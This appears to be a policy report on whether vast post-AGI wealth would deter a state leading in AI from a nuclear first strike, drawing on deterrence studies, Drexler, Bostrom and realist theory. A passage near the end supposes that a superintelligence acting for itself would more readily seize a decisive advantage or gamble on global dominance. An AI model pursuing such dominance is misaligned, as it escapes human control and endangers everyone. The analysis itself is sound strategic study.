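# Post-AGI Abundance and the Incentive to Launch a Nuclear First Strike

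## Nuclear deterrence and the choice facing a state that leads in AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Many researchers and company leaders expect it to raise economic output enormously. They also expect that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could give the state that controls it a large military lead. Some states that might fall behind have nuclear weapons, which raises the question of whether the leading state would use its advantage to destroy those weapons while it could.

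Some writers think a leading state would be foolish to launch a first strike, because it would be about to become far richer than any state in history and could lose everything if the attack failed. They think giving its rivals a share of the gains would be safer. Critics reply that governments care more about being stronger than their rivals than about being rich, or that a weaker state could not trust a promised share and might attack first to escape permanent subordination. Few authors apply the argument from abundance directly to a nuclear first strike, so much of the debate extends general claims about wealth, power and war to this decision.

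### First strikes and second strikes

In this report, a nuclear first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. Its targets are missile silos, submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and the networks that carry launch orders. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb such an attack and still retaliate with devastating nuclear force. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, said in an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that a first strike "would be suicidal" while both sides have a second-strike capability.

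Nuclear states therefore spend heavily on hiding and duplicating their forces. The United States keeps missiles in hardened silos, on submarines and on bombers, so that no single method of attack can reach all of them. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks, but American politicians judged that their voters would not accept this.

The threat of retaliation also limits what a stronger state can demand short of war. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace who appeared with Lalwani, pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. Yet Washington has little leverage over Moscow on matters that Russia's leaders consider vital, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation. Winter-Levy said the balance of nerves decides such contests more than the balance of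 power does.

### How AI might weaken a second strike

An AI lead would upset this arrangement only if it made retaliation doubtful. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to superintelligence, states that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it undermines a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, name the two outcomes. Under "subnuclear dominance", a state can subdue adversaries in many ways but leaves nuclear deterrence intact, while a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the leading state's will. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects something close to a monopoly. According to Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, he predicts that superintelligent systems will find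 an adversary's weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy doubt that AI could help an attacker destroy all of the victim's weapons, cut the links that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever it launches, though they doubt some of these more than others.

Submarines are the hardest targets. AI could combine data from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that detects faint wakes, and underwater drones could follow any submarines it found. But radar barely penetrates seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and oceans are getting noisier while submarines get quieter. A defender can also mislead sonar by playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater speaker. Since one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, an attacker that misses even one probably can't win in any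 meaningful sense.

Mobile launchers look more exposed. Machine learning is well suited to picking out a known type of vehicle from a mass of satellite images, and Winter-Levy accepts that AI could shrink the area an attacker must search and bombard by orders of magnitude. But the defender can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy vehicles, driving faster or, in a crisis, attacking the satellites.

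Missile defence would allow an attacker to leave a few enemy weapons intact and intercept them in flight. The system would have less than 30 minutes to detect, track and hit missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. AI may get better at telling warheads from decoys, but rivals have good reason to hide or falsify the data it would learn from, and decoys cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy estimated that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but would not stop Russia's, could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

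The two are least sure about command networks. A cyberattack might delay a launch order long enough for other weapons to destroy the forces awaiting it, and exploitable flaws almost certainly exist. But the attacker cannot rehearse on the real network, because an intrusion could look like the start of a war. Cutting off a government also does not guarantee that its forces will hold fire. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation, and the commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to launch automatically if the country's leadership was gone.

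Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, takes the opposite view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). Pimpale argues that disarming strikes have been infeasible because they cost too much, and that AI could change this. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. If AI automates the engineering and an interceptor comes to cost $100,000, while the lagging rival still pays $1 million per missile, the advantage shifts to the defender. The same savings would pay for dense constellations of radar and laser satellites to search for submarines and launchers.

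Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would make an interceptor cost about as much as a missile, but the reversal in his illustration requires a hundredfold cut. His methods for finding submarines also have gaps, since radar shows wakes only in some conditions, lasers need clear weather, and continuous tracking would depend on underwater drones that are not yet autonomous enough. Still, his argument identifies a weakness in the case for confidence in deterrence, which is that cheap countermeasures protect a rival only while they remain cheap relative to whatever the leader builds to defeat them.

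Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt, and he grants that dangerous windows could open if adaptation is slower. Some would be hard to anticipate, because a rival that would notice sensors spreading across the ocean floor might not notice that American software had suddenly become far better at reading satellite images already on file. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, goes further and claims that nuclear arsenals only provide time, which a state without a comparable AI base will not be able to use fast enough. By contrast, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon believes that countermeasures could thwart attempts to find submarines and launchers or build a leak-proof shield, and that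 even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

### What a 95% effective strike leaves behind

Even if AI enabled a first strike that destroyed 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal, the surviving 5% could still do vast damage to the United States, according to the written summary of 80,000 Hours's interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026). In the conversation itself, Winter-Levy spoke of destroying 90%.

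AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and Russia's at more than 5,000. If 5% survived a first strike, China would have about 30 left and Russia about 250. Not all of these would be ready to fire, and defences might stop some, but if only a third of China's surviving warheads got through, there would still be ten nuclear explosions on American soil.

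Going from destroying 95% of an enemy's warheads to destroying all of them is much harder than the remaining 5% suggests. If each of 600 warheads had an independent chance of escaping, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each one to have an even chance of destroying them all. Real misses would cluster, because a submarine that escapes detection keeps all its warheads. This makes destroying every warhead somewhat more likely than the calculation implies, but it also means that many more warheads would survive if the attack failed.

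"95% effective" can also mean that the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying every warhead and a 5% chance of failing. Such a strike may bring no retaliation, whereas one that reliably leaves 30 warheads is likely to bring some, so the first might tempt a leader when the second would not.

Strategists disagree about how much partial success is worth. In the dominant academic view, a few dozen surviving weapons deter about as well as a few hundred. American policy has long leaned towards "damage limitation", the idea that losing two cities is far less bad than losing 20, so the ability to destroy most of an enemy's arsenal is valuable. Winter-Levy thinks technical analysis cannot settle what level of damage is unacceptable, because that is a political question.

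### How live the worry is in late 2026

Chinese military researchers fear that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports this finding from a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, which Chris Buckley published in *The New York Times* on 23 November 2026. Two authors at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing warned that the United States could cut the time it takes to make nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. China is meanwhile making its forces harder to destroy. It has about 620 warheads, and forecasters widely expect it to have about 1,000 by 2030. It has also built some 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine.

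Such studies are evidence of what Chinese specialists fear, but only indirect evidence of what China's leaders believe or what the Pentagon intends. On the American side, Scharre and Depp (2026) found in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to using it for planning and intelligence analysis. This would do little to reassure Beijing, because an attacker could use better intelligence analysis to find mobile launchers.

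Rendall and his co-authors warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a group of American and Chinese security experts urged both governments in September 2026 to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, which could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

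The treaties that might calm such fears are in poor shape. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. A spring conference to review the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended without agreement on a final document, as Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes. On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen, repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) records no timetable for that dialogue and no plan to negotiate arsenal reductions. China has consistently refused three-way cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. In a small sign of movement, Xi Jinping's statement left out the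 usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### The options of the leader and the laggard

Most writing on AI and deterrence concerns whether a state could disarm a rival, rather than whether it would want to try. Lalwani considers the second question by imagining an aide telling the president that an AI system knows, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons are. Would he believe it, and would he then launch hundreds of warheads based on a capability that nobody had been able to test? The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union.

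The argument from abundance concerns whether a government would want to launch a first strike. It is strongest when the strike has a real chance of either succeeding or failing. A government would not be tempted by a strike that had no chance of success, and guaranteed success would remove the fear of retaliation, on which much of the argument rests.

In this section, the leader is the state ahead in AI and in the economic and military power that follows from it. The laggard is a nuclear-armed state that is behind and expects to fall further behind. The leader can choose to strike first. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the only state with AGI might attack before its rivals obtained it, and that a state that had disarmed the others could demand tribute or annex territory.

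The leader can instead share the gains, giving the laggard enough wealth or technology that it prefers peace to fighting. Rendall and colleagues report the hope that growth might ease tensions and largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict. This hope concerns conflict in general, so applying it to a bargain between nuclear rivals requires further argument.

The leader can also keep its lead peacefully and share nothing. Goldstein and Salib describe a version of this, in which an AGI superpower wins proxy wars around the world but does not invade states whose nuclear arsenals remain intact. This option matters for the abundance argument because showing that a strike is too risky does not show that the leader will share.

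The laggard can accept its position, with or without a share of the abundance, or attack early. A laggard that accepts its position can still strengthen its deterrent. Pimpale expects a threatened state to build more silos, submarines and launchers, and Goldstein and Salib add that it might give lower commanders launch authority or install its own version of Dead Hand, which would raise the risk of accidental war. An early attack could escalate from sabotaging the leader's AI training to bombing data centres, which Pimpale thinks would probably start a war, and then to using nuclear weapons. He also argues that action against the leader's AI works only before the gap has grown too large, so a laggard that intends to act has reason to act soon.

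Each side must also guess what the other will do. A leader that expects an early attack has a motive to strike other than greed. A laggard that sees the leader launch radar satellites and interceptors cannot easily tell whether they are meant to protect a peaceful lead or to prepare a disarming strike, because the same equipment would serve either purpose.

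## The case that abundance makes a first strike a bad bet

According to the argument from abundance, a first strike would risk nearly everything the leader has for something it hardly needs. Suppose AGI raises the world's output a thousandfold. Even a modest share would make the leader far richer than any state today, and each further slice would matter less to it than the one before. A successful strike might win it a larger share, but a failed one could bring nuclear retaliation, which would destroy its cities and the economy that was about to make it rich. The leader should therefore share the gains or keep growing in peace.

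The argument combines the work of several writers. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, and the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse supply most of the economic steps, but they apply them to conflict in general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses nuclear first strikes directly, though not in connection with abundance. The advice for a leader considering a first strike is an inference from their combined work.

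### How much there might be to share

Drexler's thousandfold figure is an illustration, not a forecast, and physics may allow much more. The researcher Carl Shulman estimates that capturing 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would supply about a million watts per person (Wiblin and Harris 2024, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*). A human brain runs on 20 watts, so computers as efficient as brains could run 50,000 minds for every living person on that power. At $100 an hour, that much skilled labour would cost around $50 billion a year per person. Nobody would pay today's wages for labour so plentiful, so the figure measures productive capacity, not income.

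*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) starts with a more modest claim, that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, which alone would more than double average incomes. Abundant AI and robot labour could then raise them dramatically again.

Experts disagree about how much AGI would speed up progress and growth. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production, and the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal denies that AI can end scarcity at all. Tom Davidson acknowledges in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that most economists do not expect AGI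 to speed up growth significantly. This disagreement matters because the argument depends on vast growth. If output only doubled, the leader would still have strong reasons to want a bigger share of it.

### Drexler's model of a growing total

Drexler presented his model in a 2018 talk in London and developed it in an essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). In it, two parties, A and B, divide resources. If the total is fixed, any gain for A is a loss for B, so their interests are directly opposed.

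Drexler then measures how much the resources are worth to each party on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling adds the same value. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds as much value as going from $100 million to $200 million. This is a simple way to represent diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit of a resource adds less value than the one before.

He shows the results in diagrams, and the table below gives them as numbers. A and B each start with half of the original total. The figures show how many times each party's resources double from their starting level, and a negative figure means that they shrink.

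| Total resources | Value to each of an equal split | Value to A of taking 90% | Value to B of being left with 10% | A's extra value from taking 90% instead of half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.85 | −2.32 | 0.85 |
| 50% larger | 0.58 | 1.43 | −1.74 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 times larger | 9.97 | 10.81 | 7.64 | 0.85 |

With a 50% expansion, both parties can gain at once, which was impossible before. But A still has a strong motive to be greedy. Taking 90% of the total more than doubles the benefit A would get from an equal split. It also leaves B with less than a third of what B had at the start, so B would have strong reason to resist.

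With a thousandfold expansion, B ends up 200 times richer than before even if A takes 90%. A also has much less reason to take that much, because an equal split gives it about 92% of the value it would get from taking 90%, compared with about 41% under the 50% expansion.

In the 2018 talk, Drexler compared two ways A and B could divide resources after growth. In one, A takes all of the new resources and B keeps what it had. In the other, A takes 90% of the total and B gets 10%. B prefers the first when growth is small, because 10% of the total would be less than it already had, but much prefers the second when growth is enormous. Drexler calls the region in which every party makes very large gains "Paretotopia", after the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

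No past government has faced such a choice. Drexler puts typical world growth at about 3.5% a year. At that rate, the economy takes about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold. Leaders have therefore fought over resources that were nearly fixed over any period they cared about.

### Why the extra share looks small from today

The last column of the table shows that taking 90% of the economy instead of half is worth 0.85 doublings on a logarithmic scale, whether the economy is its current size or a thousand times larger. This is a problem for Drexler's argument, because it means logarithmic utility alone does not make greed less rewarding as the economy grows.

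Drexler addresses this in a footnote. He imagines someone who lives on $100,000 a year, and compares a rise to $200,000 with a rise from $100 million to $200 million. The formula gives both steps the same value, but most people would be far keener to double their present income than to double a windfall that had already changed their lives. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the chooser's starting point. To a leader in today's economy, 1,000 times its present wealth and 1,800 times both look like unimaginable riches.

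As Drexler says, this argument works only if the leader makes a single decision that covers the whole expansion. If growth instead arrives over a decade and the leader makes a series of small decisions, a government that is already 100 times richer may take that wealth for granted and judge the next doubling from there. A first strike might become feasible at any point during that growth, so by the time the leader had to choose, they might no longer have the perspective that Drexler relies on.

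The argument is stronger if extra wealth loses its value faster than logarithmic utility implies. Economists measure this rate with an index of relative risk aversion, on which logarithmic utility scores 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people usually score above 1, and that American federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4. At 1.4, the extra value of taking 90% instead of half is about 16 times smaller in an economy that has grown a thousandfold than in today's economy. The gain from taking the larger share then shrinks with growth, whatever the leader's starting position. But these figures describe how people value their own incomes, and a government may want resources for reasons that have little to do with consumption.

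Drexler gives two more reasons to expect the benefits of a larger share to shrink. First, some wants can be fully met, so a population that already has excellent food, housing and medicine gains little from twice as much of them. Second, a growing part of the economy consists of non-rivalrous goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others. For example, if the leader gives a rival the design for a new drug, the leader can still use it.

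He concedes that neither applies well to positional goods, such as status, whose value depends on having more than others. Vast wealth could soften the problem by letting everyone live well while the present ranking of rich and poor stayed the same. In the 2018 talk, he suggested that billionaires could build starships while the global poor had only orbital spacecraft, and insisted that he was serious. He admits that a desire for power over others is harder to satisfy.

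### What a failed grab would cost

Even if the extra 0.85 doublings never lost their appeal, the leader would have to weigh them against the equal share it would be risking. A state that forfeits that share gives up about half a doubling if the expansion is 50%, and about ten doublings if it is thousandfold. The potential loss therefore grows with abundance while the gain from greed stays the same, assuming only ordinary logarithmic utility. This is probably the strongest part of the case because it does not depend on the footnote about perspective.

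Drexler wrote in 2018 that "greed brings risk." A party that tries to take everything creates opposition that would not otherwise exist, while one that seeks a division others consider reasonably fair is more likely to win their support. He thinks the expected gain from trying to take everything is negative once the chance of a damaging conflict is included. He does not give a probability of failure or work out how high it would have to be for the expected gain to be negative.

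Drexler gives "global destruction" as an example of what conflict might cause, but he does not mention nuclear weapons or disarming strikes. His argument still applies to a first strike, which is an extreme way of seeking a larger share and provokes opposition in the form of retaliation. If a strike destroyed 95% of China's arsenal, China could aim its remaining 30 or so warheads at the data centres, chip factories and power stations on which the leader's abundance would depend. The leader could then lose its future wealth as well as many of its people.

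MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion for a slightly different reason. They expect the United States and China, by default, to compete for a greater share of the world's resources, perhaps by sabotaging each other. But if cooperation helps the world reach abundance safely, a smaller share of the much larger total could be worth more than a country could expect from winning the contest. For example, suppose cooperation gives the leader 40% of an economy that has grown a thousandfold, while a destructive contest gives it 90% of one that has grown only tenfold. The leader would then have more than 40 times as much if it cooperated.

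By this calculation, even a leader that valued every dollar equally would prefer to cooperate, so the argument does not require diminishing marginal utility. It does require that conflict prevent or greatly reduce the abundance. That is plausible for a failed first strike or a long struggle between superpowers. It is less plausible for a quick and complete success, after which the leader would still have its AI systems and factories and its economy could keep growing.

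MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss nuclear first strikes separately, without reference to abundance. They warn that a state with truly effective missile defence could strike without fear of retaliation, even if it did not destroy all of its enemy's arsenal. The fear of losing future wealth would no longer restrain such a state, however rich it expected to become. They add that a leading military power might feel pressure to strike before losing its advantage if it expected others to develop the same defence.

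A leader may also have to decide whether to strike before most of the new wealth has arrived. In the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that threats to nuclear deterrence would arise at about the point when AI made economic growth accelerate enormously. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people become more cautious as they get richer, and they hope that society can capture more of the wealth from advanced AI before the greatest dangers arrive. If the dangers come first, that caution would have to come from wealth that leaders only expect.

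Leaders must also believe the forecast of abundance. MacAskill and Moorhouse write only that decision-makers might care less about gaining a larger share if they knew what was coming. Drexler said that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd in a future of great abundance. A government that expected ordinary growth would not see it that way. In 2018 Drexler thought governments could not seriously discuss growth on this scale. He proposed that researchers and informal diplomats draft policies in advance, so that governments would have something to adopt when events discredited their old assumptions.

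### Why a government might decline to use a decisive advantage

Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether an organisation that could dominate the world would do so. He uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to make this possible, and "singleton" for the single global decision-making authority that might result. Several of his reasons why a human organisation might hold back become stronger if a thousandfold expansion occurs, though none of them depends on it.

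One argument is that people and governments do not usually value resources without limit. Bostrom observes that a person will not typically bet all her capital on a 50% chance of doubling it, and a state will not typically risk all its territory for a 10% chance of expanding it tenfold. Both bets leave the gambler, on average, with what it had before, so a state that valued territory strictly in proportion to its size would be indifferent. Refusing them shows some aversion to ruin, but it does not show how a state would respond to much better odds, such as a 95% chance of success.

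A government's utility may also be bounded, meaning no amount of resources can raise it above some ceiling. Bostrom does not connect this to abundance, but a government whose fair share already brought it close to its ceiling would have almost nothing to gain from a strike and nearly everything to lose.

Governments may not try to maximise anything. Some settle for a good enough outcome, and some treat certain acts as forbidden whatever the benefits. Bostrom adds that people often seem to act out an identity or a social role rather than pursue a particular objective. A president who thinks of himself as a defender of his country may find it hard to order the unprovoked killing of millions. Even successful revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, and this uncertainty also tends to deter people from acts that are irreversible, unprecedented and contrary to accepted norms,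 as a disarming nuclear strike would be.

Bostrom also describes a coordination problem among those who would seize power. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the rest, 35 of the 60 might later do the same to the other 25. Members who foresee this have a reason to keep the existing rules. The problem seems more serious for a conspiracy or an alliance than for a single state, whose government can usually stop a faction from breaking away.

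His last reason is cost, and here he explicitly discusses nuclear first strikes. During its nuclear monopoly after 1945, the United States could have attempted world conquest only at a moral, economic and human cost that he calls "almost unthinkably large". But he thinks greater technological superiority would reduce that cost. If a country could disarm every other nation at the press of a button, without killing anybody or damaging much, he expects it would find a first strike much more tempting.

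Bostrom thinks that, on balance, the considerations make it more likely that a future power with superintelligence and a large enough lead would use that lead to form a singleton, though possibly by persuasion instead of force. His reasons for restraint, like the argument from abundance, are strongest while a strike remains dangerous and destructive.

He also doubts that the same restraints would apply to an AI system acting for itself. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises the chapter as suggesting that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage. In the discussion below it, a reader called Larks applied the point to the American monopoly. Larks thought the United States would probably have declined a gamble with a 50% chance of global dominance and a 50% chance of destruction, whereas an AI that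 was not averse to risk might have accepted it. A government that let such a system plan its nuclear strategy could lose some of the caution that the abundance argument relies on.

### Outgrowing rivals without a war

A leader that doesn't want to share may still have little reason to strike, because it might become dominant just by growing faster. Davidson examines this possibility in his essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and calls his conclusions tentative.

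Davidson's argument begins with a feedback loop. Today a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. After AGI it could spend that output on chips and robots, whose work would pay for still more chips and robots. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets how strongly size affects growth.

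Suppose one country starts out twice as large as another and initially grows by 10% a year, while its rival grows by 5%. Under the equation, it is three times as large as its rival after five years and 11 times as large after nine. If both grew at the same constant rate, it would stay twice as large. In their introduction to Shulman's interview, Wiblin and Harris describe the end of such a process, in which a country that delays risks being disempowered by rivals whose economies become 10, 100 and then 1,000 times larger than its own.

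Trade complicates this because smaller countries that trade with one another grow as a single bloc, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a comparable shift could raise the US share to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half. Breaking off trade would hurt the leader, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but if its economy were doubling every year, it might accept a brief setback in return for lasting dominance.

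Davidson finds it a more convincing objection that laggards can copy the leader's technology. The leader has to invent each technology, while others can buy it, take it apart, steal it or learn it from people who know how it works. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An AI system built in America might teach German workers to make advanced robots in German factories, which would spread the knowledge to Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

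A country could also turn a temporary lead into a permanent one by claiming resources in space, including most of the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a state could come to dominate others utterly this way, without military action and without making them poorer in absolute terms. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of these resources, especially if others saw this coming and tried to prevent it.

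Davidson deliberately leaves out military questions, including whether rivals would use force to stop a country from pulling ahead, so he draws no conclusion about first strikes. But one can infer from his work that a leading country which expects to produce 90% of the world's output within a few decades gains little by fighting for it now. Waiting would also let it build better sensors and defences, which makes an immediate strike even less attractive. This may only justify postponing a strike, though, because a country that had outgrown everyone else might eventually be able to disarm them at very little risk.

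Much therefore depends on how long an AI lead would last. In one view described by RAND, an American research organisation, AGI resembles earlier technologies, and early advantages erode as rivals invest and imitate. In the other, a leader could entrench its position permanently, which would allow it to be patient. If its lead would erode instead, it cannot count on outgrowing its rivals, and a government that cared about dominance might feel that it had to use its military advantage before losing it.

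The peaceful route also conflicts with the proposal to share. To outgrow its rivals, the leader must withhold its technology, which is among the most useful things it could offer them in exchange for peace. It could try to give rivals finished goods, such as medicines and cheap energy, while withholding the means to produce these goods, which would make rivals both richer and more dependent.

A leading country's rivals might not wait for it to outgrow them. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else, provided the others did not attack it or impose a very strong trade embargo. That condition is hard to meet when the rivals have nuclear weapons.

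## The case that states care more about relative power than about wealth

Realists, a school of international relations scholars, think governments mostly want to be at least as strong as anyone who might threaten them. On this view, a leader offered half of an economy that had grown a thousandfold would worry about what a rival would do with the other half. The argument from abundance relies instead on the assumption that governments want resources for what those resources can provide.

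### Why states ask who gains more

Realists begin with the absence of a world government to protect states from attack, which means each state must rely on its own strength and guess how others will use theirs. Kenneth Waltz, who set out the modern version of the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), concluded that insecure states judge a mutually profitable deal by which side will gain more. If the benefits divide two to one, the state with the larger share can spend its surplus on weapons and later damage or destroy the other. Waltz thought that even very large gains for both sides would not persuade them to cooperate while each feared how the other would use its new capabilities. His argument, though not written about AI, applies directly to a promise of abundance.

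Joseph Grieco expressed this idea as a formula in a 1988 article. A state values a deal at U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k measures how much it minds falling behind. Grieco expected k to be high between adversaries, on matters of security, and where the partner could easily turn its gains into power. All three conditions would hold for a bargain over AGI between nuclear rivals.

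Suppose a deal would give one state 400 units and its rival 600. If k is the weight the first state puts on the gap, it would value the deal at 400 − 200k and refuse it if k were above 2. If the deal were a thousand times smaller, the state would value it at 0.4 − 0.2k and still refuse it if k were above 2. Growth increases the gain and the gap in proportion, so it cannot change the decision of a state that puts enough weight on the gap. An equal split would leave no gap, and Grieco's state would then welcome abundance as any other state would.

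John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers can never be sure how much power is enough, so they try to gain as much as they safely can. In his view, they value wealth largely because it pays for armies. He thought they also seek nuclear superiority, the ability to devastate a rival without fear of serious retaliation, but that rivals would usually prevent them from achieving it. If he is right, a feasible disarming strike would offer a leading state something it already wanted, however rich it was.

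### Why a thousandfold expansion leaves the ranking unchanged

Suppose two states have equal shares of the world's resources, and one wants to be nine times as strong as the other. It needs 90% of the total, however large that total is. If both states grow a thousandfold, each becomes far richer, but neither gets any closer to dominating the other.

Drexler's case depends on the parties caring more about how much they have than about how it compares with what others have. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, treats everything states might fight over as zero-sum, like Drexler's fixed total. It gives the example of a 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the existing line along their disputed border. Goodwill followed, but India still had less land than it wanted and China kept what it had. The post treats the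 goodwill as a benefit of the agreement, separate from the division of land. Abundance could likewise be an enormous benefit of peace between nuclear rivals, but they would still have to settle who controls Taiwan, or whose satellites may track whose submarines.

Caring about relative power gives a leading state a clearer reason not to share than to strike first. A leader that can outgrow its rivals would lose relative power by giving the laggard half. It would have a motive to strike only if it expected its lead to fade, or if economic size did not give it the control it wanted.

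### Goods that growth cannot multiply

Some governments may want rank for its own sake as well as for safety. The economist Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional good" in 1976, used it more broadly than Drexler does. Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025) reconstructs Hirsch's definition as scarce goods whose supply can't be increased, or can barely be increased, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. Old master paintings are scarce because the painters are dead. Status symbols are scarce for a social reason, since they lose their appeal when everyone has one. Leadership is scarce partly because people enjoy it less when they have to share it.

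Tyssedal's *The Mirage of Abundance* (2026) argues that AI cannot end scarcity. His research concerns conflicts over access to goods of this sort, including unspoiled nature, urban housing, attractive jobs and high status. His examples involve people rather than states, so extending the argument to nuclear rivals is an inference, but status, territory and dominance all seem to be goods of the same kind.

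Economic growth cannot give every state more status, territory or dominance. Status is the clearest example, because only one country can be the most admired in the world. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) predicts that physical space on Earth will probably become more valuable as the economy grows, because its supply is fixed while other inputs multiply. A thousandfold expansion of the economy would not create a second Taiwan or Kashmir. Dominance is also limited, because two states cannot each have the final say over the other.

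Hirsch's account of competition for such goods also explains why more wealth may not calm it. A house in a particular neighbourhood goes to the bidder who can pay most, so if everyone's income doubles, the price rises and the same person gets the house. When more people pursue leadership jobs, they spend longer in education to get jobs that once required less. States competing for first place could similarly each spend a thousand times as much on weapons and still have the same ranking as before.

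This competition is wasteful, which gives both sides a reason to agree on limits. Tyssedal also points out that the competition is not strictly zero-sum when supply is only nearly fixed, and that a fixed supply matters little if people will accept substitutes. A government that wants an island for its fish or shipping lanes might settle for cheap synthetic food or another route, but one that regards the island as part of the nation would not. People also compete for houses and jobs without trying to kill one another, so positional goods alone cannot explain why a government would risk its cities. The government must also want first place badly enough to take that risk, and a country in ruins after a failed strike would have lost its rank as well as its wealth.

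### Relative power in AGI strategy

Writers on AGI strategy often start from realist assumptions. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a world with no central authority, where states build up their strength for security rather than dominance, and therefore try to preserve their relative power. It treats economic growth as part of this competition. A state's influence used to rest on wealth and population, but a large collection of capable AI agents could rival a skilled workforce, so power would come to depend on how good a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them.

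Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare a state with a strategic monopoly on power to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime impossible to remove. A share of the wealth would be poor compensation for rivals, because the dominant state could take it back at any time.

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not recommend a first strike. It predicts that any state's attempt at an AI monopoly will provoke rivals to sabotage its AI projects, through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction" and argues that it could be stable if states manage it carefully. Realist assumptions can therefore lead to mutual restraint, though this restraint depends on threats and not on shared wealth.

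Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how decisive a lead in superintelligence could be. In that war, an American-led coalition with better technology destroyed much of Iraq's large army and suffered few losses. If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, a lead of a few years could amount to a similar technological gap. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat is weak evidence of what a technological lead could achieve against a state that does.

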